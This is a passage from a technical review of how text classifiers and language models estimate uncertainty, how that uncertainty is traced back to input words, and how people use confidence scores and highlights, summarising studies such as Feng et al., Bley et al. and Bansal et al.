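The ordinary softmax probability takes no extra computation, so dropout has to be clearly better to justify its many passes. Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022) compared the two in *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, using newsgroup posts, three sets of reviews, and Wikipedia sentences that might need a citation. To save time, they ran 50 dropout passes through only the last part of each network.

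With BERT embeddings, the calibration errors of the two methods differed by less than one percentage point on every dataset. Holm and colleagues also removed the least certain predictions under each method and measured the F1 score of the rest. On newsgroup posts, removing 40% of predictions raised F1 from 0.858 to 0.974 with softmax. With the dropout passes, it raised F1 from 0.859 to 0.949 when they averaged the passes and to 0.970 when they counted how often the passes disagreed. The dropout passes took at least ten times as long as the single softmax pass.

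When the researchers added random noise to the embeddings of the newsgroup posts, softmax became highly overconfident and dropout did better. They conclude that softmax can be enough when a model is accurate and computing time matters, but not when accuracy is likely to be low. Slang or a new topic could make a social-media classifier less accurate, though random noise only crudely imitates either. Full dropout might also have done better than the version they used, which needed less computation, and temperature scaling might have improved softmax.

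### Can word scores predict confidence?

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) tested how much one can learn about a model's confidence from its word scores. They trained convolutional networks, LSTMs and BERT models on film reviews, tweets and pairs of sentences, training each type of model five times on each dataset. They compared gradient methods with occlusion, LIME and Shapley sampling, which approximates Shapley values from random combinations of words, but they did not test LRP.

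For faithfulness, they masked from 0% to 100% of the words, most important first, and measured the area under the performance curve. A lower area means that the method found the words the model needed. For confidence, they scored the words for every class and calculated how far the scores for the predicted class differed from those for the others. A logistic regression then predicted the model's confidence from these differences. Because the models were nearly always confident, the researchers also ran a version that repeated the less confident examples, so that the regression couldn't succeed by always predicting the average. On tweets, that version gave these errors:

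| Method | BERT, area | BERT, confidence error | CNN, area | CNN, confidence error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 39.3 | 0.255 | 35.7 | 0.248 |
| Gradient times input, length | 37.0 | 0.252 | 35.9 | 0.248 |
| Gradient times input, average | 55.5 | 0.237 | 64.5 | 0.135 |
| Occlusion | 52.2 | 0.247 | 61.2 | 0.250 |
| LIME | 42.2 | 0.232 | 65.8 | 0.202 |
| Shapley sampling | 53.0 | 0.169 | 64.7 | 0.148 |

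"Length" and "average" are two ways of pooling a word's embedding dimensions. The length drops the signs and the average keeps them.

Gradient methods pooled by length were the most faithful but among the worst at predicting confidence. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that Shapley sampling, LIME and occlusion predict confidence best, which they expected because all three change the text and measure the effect on the output. But on these tweets, occlusion had almost no advantage over the gradient methods.

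Signed gradient times input predicted confidence most accurately for the convolutional network. Models A and B suggest why. In such a network, the word scores for a class add up to the class score, apart from constants, so the differences between classes' word scores add up to the differences between class scores, which determine confidence. Pooling by length loses these totals. In BERT, layer normalisation removes most of the total, which would explain why the same method did much worse there. LRP should also predict confidence well for the convolutional network, but this would need testing.

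The regression had an advantage over a person looking at a heatmap because it received unscaled scores for every class. Its best average error on BERT was still 0.169, which is large given that the model outputs its exact confidence.

### High confidence on nonsense

The model's own confidence can be badly wrong too. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* using input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word from a text and rescores the remaining words for as long as the prediction stays the same. They measured importance as gradient times input, using the gradient of the predicted answer's probability.

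Removing words from the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" left only "did", although one would expect the most important words to remain. The model still gave the right answer about a passage on Tesla, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

This was typical of their three main tasks, which were answering questions about a passage, answering questions about an image, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Reduction left an average of 1.5 to 2.3 words, with little or no loss in the model's confidence. People scored 31.7 on the reduced questions about passages and 80.6 on the full ones. When people had to choose between a reduced text and one with randomly deleted words, they split almost evenly. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis.

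In another question, "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word. The passage also described where the other team practised, so nobody could answer the question without that word. Yet when it was removed, the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. Feng and colleagues blame the model for this more than they blame the explanation. The low score for "Broncos" correctly showed that the model hardly used the name.

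Heatmaps also changed sharply during reduction. In one example, removing a single unimportant word moved "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A heatmap of a text reduced to "did" would show that word in full colour, because rescaling always gives full colour to the only word left.

Temperature scaling can't solve this problem, because it applies one temperature to all texts. A temperature high enough to make the model doubtful about "did" would make it doubtful about sensible questions too. Feng and colleagues instead continued training the models with an added term that rewarded spreading probability evenly over the answers to reduced texts:

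log-likelihood on normal texts + λ × entropy on reduced texts

Entropy is highest when all answers are equally probable. λ sets the weight of the new term. Training with this term hardly changed accuracy on normal texts. For questions about passages, the average reduced length rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and people's score on the reduced questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened texts didn't have this effect.

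These were LSTM-based networks from before BERT, so the numbers are weak evidence about current models. The experiment still shows that a model can be highly confident and give a word a strong score on a text that contains no usable evidence.

### Uncertainty in hate-speech detection

A moderation system could use uncertainty to decide which posts a person should check. Miok, Nguyen-Doan and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction Uncertainty Estimation for Hate Speech Classification*, applied Monte Carlo dropout to an LSTM for this purpose. They used three datasets, containing 100 tweets, 300 YouTube comments and another 3,000 tweets. With one embedding per text, the dropout network was the most accurate of four classifiers on all three. On the smallest dataset, its accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 70.0% for an ordinary LSTM, but the standard deviation was 10.7 points, so this is weak evidence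 of an improvement.

Miok and colleagues plotted 20 test tweets by their predicted probabilities across the dropout passes. The network misclassified three. Its predictions for two of these were uncertain, so a moderator who checked doubtful cases would probably have found them. The network labelled the third, a news item about the authorities breaking up a child-prostitution ring, as hate speech with high probability. Miok and colleagues point out that its words often occur together in hateful posts.

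This resembles the quoted "clown" example, where a classifier confuses reporting something with doing it. If every dropout pass relies on the same misleading words, the passes will agree and the estimated model uncertainty will be low. A heatmap might be more useful than an uncertainty estimate for such a post, since a moderator could see that the highlighted words came from a news report.

In *To BAN or Not to BAN*, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2020) moved the dropout into the attention layers of transformers such as BERT to give moderators reliability estimates as well as labels. They tested this on hate speech in several languages.

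### Language models as classifiers

A language model that labels texts can supply two kinds of confidence: the probability it computes for the label, as in any other classifier, and the number it writes when someone asks how sure it is.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that, in models trained on human feedback, the confidence a model states in writing can be more reliable than the probability it computes. It also cites a comparison on sentiment analysis and sentence-pair tasks in which larger models generally gave more accurate confidence estimates.

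Written confidence is still often too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions, such as logic problems from a law-school entrance test, and underconfident on easy ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate one was not the best calibrated. Neither study is mainly about text classification, but if the pattern carries over, written confidence would be least reliable on difficult posts, where moderators need it most.

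Word scores for the label don't explain why a model wrote "95%" as its confidence. The model generates that number as separate tokens with their own logits, which have to be explained separately.

In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) studied the computed probability in models that learn a classification task from a few labelled examples in the prompt. Adding examples usually improved accuracy, but the calibration error changed erratically and sometimes grew. To correct this, they built CalibFormer, a small transformer that checks how confident the model was about each example and whether it was right, then estimates the probability that the model's next prediction is correct. They trained it on three language models and ten tasks, and tested it on four other models and eight other tasks, including detecting toxic comments.

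CalibFormer cut Phi-4-mini-instruct's average calibration error across the new tasks from 18.3% to 6.1% when the prompt contained examples similar to the test text. It cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's average error from 12.2% to 4.5% when the examples were chosen at random.

CalibFormer corrects confidence by multiplying all the class scores for a text by one number. This is temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each prediction, so it can correct the confidence on individual texts, which a single temperature can't do. But if the explanation treats that number as fixed, every word score changes by the same factor, and the rescaled heatmap looks the same before and after the correction.

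## Tracing uncertainty back to words and showing it to readers

To show which words make a classifier uncertain, a method has to explain a measure of uncertainty instead of a class score. Researchers have used several measures, including the spread of predictions across dropout passes, disagreement between separately trained networks, and entropy. These measures can produce quite different results for the same text.

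### Reading the text one word at a time

The method of Andersen and colleagues needs an LSTM with dropout and has four steps:

1. Run the text through the LSTM many times with dropout on.
2. After each word, calculate the class probabilities as if the text ended there.
3. Use these probabilities to calculate the uncertainty of the text so far.
4. Give each word the change in uncertainty from the previous step.

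word uncertainty = uncertainty after the word − uncertainty before the word

The formula works for model uncertainty, data uncertainty or their total. An LSTM already updates its state at every word, so a longer text needs no extra passes.

They tried the method on film reviews from IMDB. In one test, they joined a clearly negative review of 140 words to a clearly positive one of 239 words, and the uncertainty began to rise where the sentiment changed. They also made a heatmap that colours a word blue if it reduces uncertainty and orange if it adds to it. In their example, "excellent" reduced the uncertainty, "unfortunately" raised it, and the prediction remained uncertain to the end. In general, rare words added uncertainty and the most frequent words reduced it.

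A word's score ignores everything that comes after it, so the scores depend heavily on word order. Suppose the average probability of "positive" is 0.5 before the first word. It rises to 0.9 after "thrilling start" and returns to 0.5 after "dull ending". Total uncertainty is the average probability times one minus itself, so it goes from 0.25 to 0.09 and back to 0.25. If the review instead reads "Dull start, thrilling ending", the probability might fall to 0.1 and return to 0.5. The scores are then:

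| Review | "Thrilling" | "Dull" |
|---|---|---|
| "Thrilling start, dull ending" | −0.16 | +0.16 |
| "Dull start, thrilling ending" | +0.16 | −0.16 |

Both reviews contain the same conflict, but the heatmap colours only the second half of that conflict orange. The scores usefully show where in the text the doubt arose, but a reader could easily conclude from them that one word caused it.

Andersen and colleagues describe their evaluation as preliminary. They did not delete the orange words to see whether the uncertainty fell. Their co-author Schöner (2020) tried a similar method on more kinds of text in the thesis *Detecting Uncertainty in Text Classifications*. Schöner measured how much the predictions varied after each token, using either dropout or Bayes by Backprop, which learns a probability distribution for every weight. When a positive review stood between two copies of a negative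 one, uncertainty rose at the first change of sentiment with both techniques. It faded by the end of the positive review with Bayes by Backprop but persisted with dropout, so a word's uncertainty also depends on how the developer samples the networks.

Schöner also gave a film-review classifier a weather forecast. The classifier leaned towards "negative", but its uncertainty stayed high throughout. This uncertainty is sensible because the text isn't a film review, though no single word is responsible for it.

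The method is harder to apply to transformers and bidirectional LSTMs, a known complication that Schöner lists. In these networks, the numbers for an early word depend on later words, so they don't represent the text up to that point. A developer could run the model separately on the text up to each token, but a 400-token review would need 400 times as many passes.

### Words that count against the prediction

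*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations* (Chen, Du and Ji, 2022) uses ordinary word scores to explain uncertainty. Chen, Du and Ji score words for a calibrated classifier's predicted class and call those with the most negative scores uncertain words. In one example, a classifier labelled a film review positive with 69% confidence. Removing the uncertain words "dreadful" and "hard" raised its confidence to 93%.

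They tested this with BERT and RoBERTa on film reviews, toxic Wikipedia comments and the political leaning of senators' tweets, using leave-one-out and Shapley sampling to score the words. They removed ten uncertain words from each film review and five from each of the other texts, and found that both methods identified words that had limited the model's confidence. For leave-one-out, this is close to true by definition, because a word gets a negative score only if removing it raises the confidence. Higher confidence also doesn't make a prediction more trustworthy. For example, Feng and colleagues raised a model's confidence by reducing a question to the word "did".

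The lists of uncertain words are still informative. In film reviews, words that supported one label, such as "great" or "bad", often became uncertain words when the model predicted the other label. Negations such as "not" and "no" stood out among the uncertain words but not among the words that supported predictions.

LRP can also find such words when applied to the difference between class scores. In model A from the previous section, "dull" has a relevance of −5.1, and setting the word to zero raises the confidence from 0.525 to 0.994. In model B, "dull" has a relevance of −10, but the confidence is already 0.998. A strongly negative word therefore doesn't show that a model is uncertain, since other words may outweigh it.

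A text without any opposing words can also be uncertain, like the restaurant review that consisted only of "good" or Schöner's weather forecast. Uncertain words can explain doubt that comes from conflicting evidence, but not from missing evidence.

Chen and colleagues also recruited online workers for two tasks. In the first, the workers saw the important words highlighted and guessed the model's label. In the second, they saw the prediction and its confidence, and judged whether removing the uncertain words would raise the confidence. With Shapley sampling, they gave these shares of correct answers:

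| Texts | BERT, label | BERT, confidence | RoBERTa, label | RoBERTa, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 67.5% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Toxic comments | 86.7% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Senators' tweets | 82.5% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 65.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that people understand explanations of uncertainty better than explanations of labels. The two tasks are too different to support this conclusion. The method selects words whose removal should raise the model's confidence, so a worker who always answered "yes" in the second task would probably have done well. The study gives better evidence that people like the additional information, since 71% of the workers wanted to see uncertain words as well as important ones.

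### Disagreement between models

A single set of word scores can't measure model uncertainty, but several sets can. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, start with an ensemble of networks trained for the same task, or with several dropout passes through one network. They explain each output with LRP or gradient times input, then calculate how the scores vary together:

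uncertainty score for inputs i and j = average over models of (Rᵢ − mean Rᵢ) × (Rⱼ − mean Rⱼ)

Here Rᵢ is the relevance of input i in one model. The result is the covariance of the relevances of inputs i and j, or the variance if i and j are the same input.

Suppose two models give these scores for the positive class:

| | "Thrilling" | "Dull" | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | +6 | −4 | 2 |
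| Second model | +6 | −2 | 4 |
| Mean | +6 | −3 | 3 |
| Variance | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All the variance in the class score comes from "dull". "Thrilling" has the highest relevance in both models but contributes nothing to the uncertainty, because its relevance is the same in both.

The covariance matters when the models disagree about more than one word. If the second model's scores were +8 and −6, both models' class scores would be 2, so the variance of the class score would be zero. Each word's relevance would still have a variance of 1, but the covariance of −1 is counted twice, once for each order of the pair, which cancels the sum of the two variances.

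A 200-word review has 40,000 such scores, too many for a heatmap, so Bley and colleagues offer two summaries. The diagonal summary keeps only each word's own variance. The marginal summary adds the word's covariance with every other word. In the last example, the models agree on the class score, but the diagonal summary still gives each word a score of 1. The marginal summary gives each word a score of 0.

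The marginal summary therefore seems more accurate, but it did worse in their benchmarks. They trained ten networks on each of seven datasets for predicting numbers such as house prices and wine quality. They then removed the inputs from most to least relevant to the uncertainty, and measured the area under the curve of the remaining variance. The table shows the averages, where lower is better:

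| Method | Ten networks | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of LRP, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| Covariance of LRP, marginal | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| Covariance of gradient times input, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| Covariance of gradient times input, marginal | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| LRP applied to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Gradient times input applied to the variance | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| Integrated gradients applied to the variance | 0.333 | 0.422 |
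| Sensitivity analysis applied to the variance | 0.482 | 0.510 |

Bley and colleagues suggest that covariances are hard to assign to single inputs and become unreliable as more inputs are removed. The diagonal summary of LRP did best on average, but it was only slightly better than LRP applied directly to the variance.

None of these datasets contained text. The closest example to a practical use for text classifiers involved photographs of faces. The researchers trained five networks to tell men from women, using only photographs of people without glasses. On new photographs of people with glasses, the uncertainty heatmaps highlighted the glasses. Further training on photographs of people with glasses reduced this uncertainty and raised accuracy from 97.9% to 98.2%. A developer might use the same method to find slang that is missing from a hate-speech classifier's training data.

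For a classifier, the variance of a class score isn't the same as doubt about the prediction. If the negative class has a score of 0, the class scores of 2 and 4 in the example give "positive" probabilities of 0.88 and 0.98, so the scores differ but both models give the label a high probability. If ten networks all give an ambiguous review a probability of 0.5, the prediction is uncertain but there may be no variance to explain.

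### Explaining entropy along a path

Entropy avoids that last problem because it is highest when all classes are equally probable:

entropy = −sum over classes of p × log(p)

Integrated gradients can explain entropy in the same way as a class score, but the usual baseline can make the word scores misleading. In model A, the baseline sets both words to zero and gives each class a probability of 0.5, which is the highest uncertainty possible with two classes. The actual text has a probability of 0.525 and almost the same entropy, so the word scores add up to about −0.001 even though the model is almost completely undecided.

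Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, solve this by starting from an input about which the model is certain. They search for this input using a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them. The input must resemble the original image and have the same predicted class, but the prediction must have almost no entropy. They then move from this image to the original through a series of generated images and divide the rise in entropy among the pixels. The pixels' scores add up to nearly all of the entropy of the model's prediction for the original image.

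Perez and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, clothing and faces, where it outperformed direct uses of integrated gradients and several other methods. Adapting it to text would require a generator that can turn a mixed review into a clear one through plausible intermediate versions. This is difficult because a word can't change gradually from "dull" to "thrilling" the way a handwritten digit can change shape.

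### Attributing a language model's uncertainty

In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) apply a path method to language models that they adapted to classify the answers to medical exam questions. Their classifiers can assign probability to a set of answers without dividing it among the individual answers. For example, a classifier might give 0.1 to answer B, 0.1 to answer C and 0.8 to "B or C". The probability of C could then be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. The width of this interval, 0.8, is their measure of model uncertainty.

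To explain the width, they use Expected Gradients, a form of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case other exam questions. On 100 questions per model, they set the embedding of the highest-scoring token to zero and measured the change in width. This change exceeded the average change for random tokens by 0.038 with SmolLM3-3B and by 0.045 with Llama-2-7B, so the method finds tokens that affect the width, but the effect is small. The method also combines the values for each token's embedding dimensions into one score by taking their length as a vector, so the scores don't show whether a token raises or lowers the uncertainty.

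The width is not a very good measure of uncertainty. Achara and colleagues found that a wrong answer had a greater width than a correct one 63.4% of the time for one model and 59.8% for the other, where chance would be 50%. The ordinary probability of the chosen answer did better, at 68.0% and 67.1%. Even a faithful explanation of the width would therefore explain a weaker sign of error than the model's existing confidence score.

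They also found a problem with using whole texts as baselines. They cut the baseline, pad it or shift its parts because it must have the same number of tokens as the question. In a case about a fictional medical condition, adding a test result to the question reduced the width by 0.479. With the adjusted baseline, the difference became an increase of 0.003. The integrated-gradients scores added up almost perfectly to this increase, so they passed the usual completeness check even though they explained the wrong difference. Running the baseline before and after the adjustment would reveal the problem without computing any word scores.

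### Ambiguous phrases

Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, look for data uncertainty in the input. Their method, ShaQ, uses language models for every step and needs no access to their weights:

1. One model finds the ambiguous phrases in the input.
2. Another writes several possible clarifications of each phrase.
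3. A third answers the question under every combination of clarifications.
4. A fourth groups answers that have the same meaning, so that the method can calculate their entropy.

A phrase's score is its Shapley value, which is the reduction in entropy from clarifying that phrase, averaged over the different orders in which one could clarify the phrases.

In their example, a man in a suit walks into "the bank", and the question is whether he wanted to make a deposit. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or a riverbank. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely and the answer is "yes" only for a customer at a financial institution. The probability of "yes" is then 1/4, so the entropy is 0.81 bits. Clarifying one phrase reduces the entropy by an average of 0.31 bits, and then clarifying the other removes the remaining 0.50. Leave-one-out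 would give each phrase 0.50, for a total of 1.00, which is more than the original uncertainty. The Shapley value gives each phrase the average of 0.31 and 0.50, or about 0.41, and these scores add up to the full 0.81.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the total score separates ambiguous inputs from clear ones. In AmbiEnt, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, an ambiguous input scored higher than a clear one in 77.7% of pairs. The best competing method reached 59.3%. The advantage was smaller on ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, where the figures were 65.8% and 60.9%.

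In another test, a language model played a user who rewrites ambiguous questions. Given ShaQ's phrase scores, the simulated user changed 5.5 words on average and reduced entropy by 0.039. Given the best competing measure, which scores only the whole question, it changed 6.5 words and reduced entropy by 0.033. The difference in entropy is small, and real users might already know which phrase was unclear.

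Lee and colleagues' calculation treats the clarifications of different phrases as independent, which seems questionable. They point out that learning that the man is a bank robber practically rules out the riverbank, yet the calculation can include a bank robber at a riverbank. The method could therefore attribute uncertainty to combinations that no reader would consider. It also depends on the first model finding the right phrases, and each additional phrase multiplies the number of combinations to answer.

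### Uncertainty about the explanation

The word scores can also be uncertain. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, studied LIME and similar methods that alter the input at random, so two runs can give different scores for the same prediction. They ran the methods repeatedly on 768 medical records for predicting who will develop diabetes, and on artificial data. The correlation between an input's importance and its uncertainty was only 0.13 on the diabetes data and 0.01 on the artificial data, so the most important inputs did not have noticeably steadier scores than the others. For some predictions, the scores hardly changed from run to run.

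LRP and gradient times input involve no random sampling, so they always give the same scores for a fixed model and text. Those scores are not necessarily faithful to the model, since a faulty LRP rule would produce the same misleading heatmap every time.

The scores can still change if a developer retrains the model. Sarpong and Commey suggest that an explanation should perhaps be a range of scores that reflects this, but they leave open what such a range would mean. The variances of Bley and colleagues offer one answer, because they show how much each word's relevance differs between models. But uncertainty about the explanation isn't the same as uncertainty about the prediction. In the example with word scores of +6 and −4 or +8 and −6, the models produced the same class score, but each word's contribution to it differed.

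### How people use confidence scores and highlights

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether a confidence score helps people decide when to follow a model. In the study, 72 online workers predicted whether people in census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker first made a prediction, then chose between it and the model's. In half of the conditions, the worker also saw the model's confidence.

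Workers who saw the model's confidence followed its predictions more often when the confidence was above 80%, while the others followed them about equally often at every confidence level. But seeing the confidence did not make the final predictions more accurate. The workers were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model, and the same cases were difficult for both. When workers were right not to rely on a low-confidence prediction, they usually had no better answer of their own. Moderators who understand a community's slang might benefit more from seeing the confidence.

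In a second experiment, a chart of Shapley values replaced the confidence score, but it didn't help workers distinguish reliable predictions from unreliable ones. This is weak evidence against explanations, since only nine people saw the chart. Zhang and colleagues also used tables of personal details rather than text.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger study that is more relevant to text classifiers. About 100 online workers in each condition judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative. Their assistant was a RoBERTa classifier with calibrated confidence. The researchers chose reviews on which the classifier was 84% accurate, close to human accuracy. They paid workers a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which nobody could earn by always following the classifier.

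Some workers saw only the prediction and its confidence, while others also saw words that LIME had highlighted. On beer reviews, the average accuracies were:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Worker alone | 82% |
| Classifier alone | 84% |
| Worker with prediction and confidence | 89% |
| Worker with prediction, confidence and highlights | 88% |

The worker and classifier together did better than either alone, but the highlights did not improve their accuracy further. Results were similar for book reviews and for questions from a law-school entrance test, which used written explanations. When Bansal and colleagues replaced the LIME highlights with phrases chosen by a person, accuracy on the reviews did not improve significantly, so poor word scores are unlikely to be the only reason the highlights didn't help.

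Highlights for the predicted class tended to make people agree with the classifier. This helped when the classifier was right. When it was wrong, the highlights made people less accurate on beer reviews, but on book reviews they improved accuracy by about 5% compared with showing only the classifier's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the classifier's mistakes on book reviews were easier to notice, so people may have learned to be careful.

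They also tried using highlights to show doubt. When confidence was below about 89%, the assistant highlighted words for both classes instead of only the predicted one. Participants then agreed less often with its uncertain predictions, as intended. But a reader can know that the assistant might be wrong without knowing the right answer, and participants' overall accuracy did not rise significantly.

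Everyone who saw highlights also saw the confidence score, so the study didn't test whether highlights help on their own. The researchers left out ambiguous reviews so that every answer would be clearly right or wrong, but an explanation of uncertainty might help most with those texts. For routine decisions, though, the study supports showing a calibrated confidence score first and adding highlights only if there is evidence that they help.

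Explanations may have little effect on people's confidence in their own decisions. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), participants who received AI advice were slightly more confident than those who received none, but adding an explanation made no measurable difference. Participants who used several confidence levels tended to be more accurate when they reported higher confidence.

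Newer work has moved from classifiers to the text that language models write. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) studies how the level of detail in an uncertainty display affects how people check a model's answers. Its word-level heatmap colours less probable words a darker red, and readers can limit the colouring to words above a chosen uncertainty threshold. If a word has several tokens, the display averages the logarithms of their probabilities. A word whose tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would get an uncertainty of 0.57. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) instead gives a word the uncertainty of its most uncertain token, which would be 0.9 if calculated from the same probabilities.

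These heatmaps resemble those of Andersen and colleagues, but they show which output words were uncertain rather than which input words caused the uncertainty. A low probability may also reflect a choice between synonyms. If a model gives "film" and "movie" equal probability, the chosen word looks uncertain even though the meaning is not in doubt. Conversely, a word can be highly probable just because it fits the sentence. *Reverse Probing* (2026) addresses this for summaries of clinical text by measuring how much the source document reduces the entropy of each word. If the reduction is close to zero, the word is fluent but has no support in the source.

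Andersen and colleagues proposed their input heatmap partly for human moderators, but nobody in these studies used one to make decisions. Chen and colleagues' workers saw uncertain words, but only guessed how the model would react to removing them. A better test would give moderators difficult posts with a confidence score, show half of the moderators the uncertainty heatmap as well, and compare how many posts each group judged correctly.
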